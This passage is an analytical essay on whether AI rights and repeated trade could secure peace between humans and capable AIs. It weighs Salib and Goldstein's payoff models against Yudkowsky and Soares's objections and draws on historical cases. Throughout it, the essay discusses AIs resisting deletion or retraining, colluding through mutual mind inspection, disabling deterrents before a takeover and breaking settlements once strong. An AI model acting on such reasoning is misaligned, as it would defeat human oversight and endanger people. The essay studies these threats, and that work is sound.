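Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer a different reason for peace, which depends on people remaining useful. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have goals of their own. Under present law, an AI's owner can delete or retrain it, which gives it a reason to resist. Its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein call either side's attempt to disable the other permanently an attack, and use these payoffs:

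| What happens | Without rights for AIs | With rights and repeated trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one side attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each after 1,667 deals |

Without rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whether or not the other attacks. An attacker gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

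Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help. They already expect deletion, so in terms of the deterrence condition a sanction costs them nothing extra.

A right not to be deleted might help, but only if there is enough to divide. Suppose people can still make AIs work for them but must treat them better. The AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. People will accept the arrangement only if they get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. With 5,000 to divide, Salib and Goldstein can give the AIs 1,500 and people 3,500. With 3,999, no split satisfies both sides. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because every improvement for the AIs reduces people's share.

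Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each party's payoff is 3 if they complete a deal and 1 if they make none. Without a court, a party that takes the goods or the money and gives nothing back gets 5, so nobody risks going first. If a court can order compensation, a party that cheats gets only 2, so both keep their word.

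No court could enforce an AI system's promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if it were broken. Peace between humans and AI systems therefore has to come from many small deals. One deal is worth far less than a successful attack, but at 3 units per deal, each side has earned 5,001 units after 1,667 deals.

### How much trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 deals understates how much trade peace requires. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. An AI that had traded for years would more plausibly keep those earnings and gain the 5,000 as well. Peace would then require each side to expect, at every point, at least 1,667 more deals.

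They also ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each future deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The same is true if each deal carries a 0.1% chance that trade will end. For peace to be worth more than an attack, the rate has to stay below 0.06% per deal. This would be easy if the two sides made thousands of deals a day, but very hard if each deal took a year.

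Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual suspicion. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking than by waiting. An AI that expects peace to be worth 10,000 should trade if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that people will do the same. If peace is worth only 5,500, it needs to see more than a two-in-three chance. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights while AIs are still weak, because giving up some profit then would show that people intend to trade.

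Salib and Goldstein's largest concession is that trade must keep benefiting AIs. They think it could do so even if AIs were better than people at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and use the chips it saved for something more valuable. But Salib and Goldstein accept that if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, its incentive would be to "let humans starve in the dark".

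They also concede that rights would make no difference to an AI strong enough to win a war while losing almost nothing. Rights could make things worse if a weaker AI used its earnings to become that strong. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. These limits are sensible, but somebody has to enforce them against AIs that are becoming richer and more capable.

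Another weakness is that the model treats humanity as one player. An AI that needed 10,000 technicians could trade with them profitably for centuries and do nothing for anyone else. Peace of this kind between AIs and humanity wouldn't necessarily protect the applicant.

### A legal order without people in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument from law in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many competing AIs, because one might gain control before the others catch up, or several might build a joint successor to pursue a mixture of their goals.

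Even if many AIs need property rules, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for those rules to include people. Two AIs could agree not to touch each other's things and divide the rest of the world between them. Taking from people wouldn't make an AI look untrustworthy to other AIs, they argue, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief.

The hen example is a good objection to the fourth step of Grace's argument. Robbing people makes other AIs fear being next only if they see the victims as members of their own group. B, the beneficiary in Weingast's game, has the same reason to stay out of A's quarrel if B can never become the victim. Grace anticipated this danger. A clear boundary between people and AIs would make it easy to treat the robbery as a special case and would help each AI predict which side the others were likely to take. Grace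 therefore wanted one law for everyone, and a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations to blur the boundary.

In a partial reply on the podcast AXRP, Assadi argues that AIs that own property would come to rely on the property system and would not want to undermine it. The discussion also covers AI retirement, which may matter because, if better models replace each model within a few years, every AI has a reason to want a rule against robbing those who are out of date. People would benefit from that rule too, but the AIs could easily limit it to retired AIs.

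Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have better ways of trusting one another. AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were honest. An AI that can check its partners' intentions doesn't need to judge them by how they treat people. It could also join a conspiracy without much fear that another member would report it. Foresight accepts part of this. It cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues in which agents that can read each other's code may cooperate where others would not, and warns that this could let AIs cooperate better than people do. The same ability could help people if some AIs wanted to protect them, because those AIs could make binding promises to act together.

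The reply ends with a thought experiment about a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. People are supposed to carry out whatever the mice choose by running over a board. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the people would soon hold the real power, but not when the arrangement would end. The comparison is persuasive about the direction of change but less so about the result, because mice can't complain, bargain or sabotage anything the people need.

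### What happened to weaker groups

Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results suggest that trade can reduce conflict, but both sides in each case were human, and neither was as helpless as people might be among far stronger AIs.

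Foreign companies and immigrants are closer to Hanson's retired person. They often can't vote, but courts enforce their contracts and few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is because dealing with them is valuable. Many of these foreigners can also leave or ask their own government for help, but people living among much stronger AIs might have nowhere else to go.

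The Portuguese Inquisition shows why everybody's interest in secure property may not be enough to protect it. According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to do business even with other Portuguese merchants, because they couldn't recover a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. The harm spread as widely as Assadi's argument implies, but the seizures continued. The Inquisition kept the money, other people bore most of the harm, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

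The treatment of the Cherokee in the United States is closer to the hen example. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government still expelled most of the Cherokee in 1838 and 1839, and Georgia distributed their land to white settlers. The precedent didn't spread, because everyone could see the boundary between the Cherokee and other Americans, who didn't conclude that their own farms were next.

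In these cases, a favourable court ruling was not enough to protect weak groups. The cases suggest that such groups do best when stronger groups gain from dealing with them or can't easily separate them from everyone else.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how far AIs will surpass people, and one another. Salib and Goldstein expect a long period in which AIs are near human level or moderately above it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect minds so fast that people will look like statues to them. Grace's argument depends less on the gap between AIs and people than on how power is distributed among the AIs. A thousand equally strong AIs could find it hard to organise a robbery, but three that were together as powerful as everyone else could do it easily.

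Counting the AIs correctly is therefore important. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so a market with a million agents might contain only three or four independent decision-makers. That is much closer to Grace's dangerous case than a market with a million independent agents would be. Rules that keep many developers in business could then protect people's property more than a new property law would.

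The two sides also disagree about whether people could still impose large losses on AIs that attacked them. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% of the original resources to each side, and both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95%, war is worth 76% to them and 4% to people, so the AIs would still gain from any settlement that left people with less than 24%. Even AIs that were certain to win would do better by settling than by fighting if the settlement left people with less than 20%.

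In this example, people are protected mainly by the damage a war would do. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over, since this would hurt AIs far more than people. But AIs would have strong reason to disable the system before attempting a takeover, and an accident could set it off. A growing AI could also accept a settlement and break it once it was strong enough to win without much damage.

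Being useful to AIs could protect people without any threat, for as long as they remained useful. But this protection would be uneven, since AIs could need some people and not others. The ability to resist could also protect people the AIs don't need, because a threat to the AIs' chips could protect a retired person as well as a technician.

Human rights would also be more secure if stronger AIs could not remove them without damaging their own. Suppose AI lenders hold mortgages on people's homes, and other AIs borrow against those mortgages. Seizing the homes would then cause losses to powerful AIs that had nothing against the owners. Shared courts and a single land registry would help for the same reason. A separate legal system for people would be easier to abolish, which is why Grace thought separate laws for people and robots would be a terrible mistake.

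AIs could still ruin people under laws that applied equally to everyone. A high land tax would break no promise and single nobody out, but people who couldn't afford it would lose their homes. Salib and Goldstein raise the reverse worry, that human governments could tax AIs until their property was worthless. They answer that this would destroy the gains from trade, but AIs would have no such gains to lose by taxing people who have nothing to trade.

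The hopeful argument also covers only the rights that AIs need for themselves. They would probably need property and contracts, but they have no obvious use for clean air, pensions or the applicant's right to have a person review her rejection. Rights like these would survive only if AIs cared about people or had agreed to protect those rights. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson prefers agreements in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, which he considers easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs will always have good values. But people would have to rely on AIs to enforce those agreements after the payments had stopped.

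Grace argues in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that AIs which wanted people to do well would in principle be far better for people than AIs which merely traded with them. That seems right at least for the applicant's review, because an AI with no use for human review would preserve it only if it valued her interests, or the law that protects them, for their own sake.
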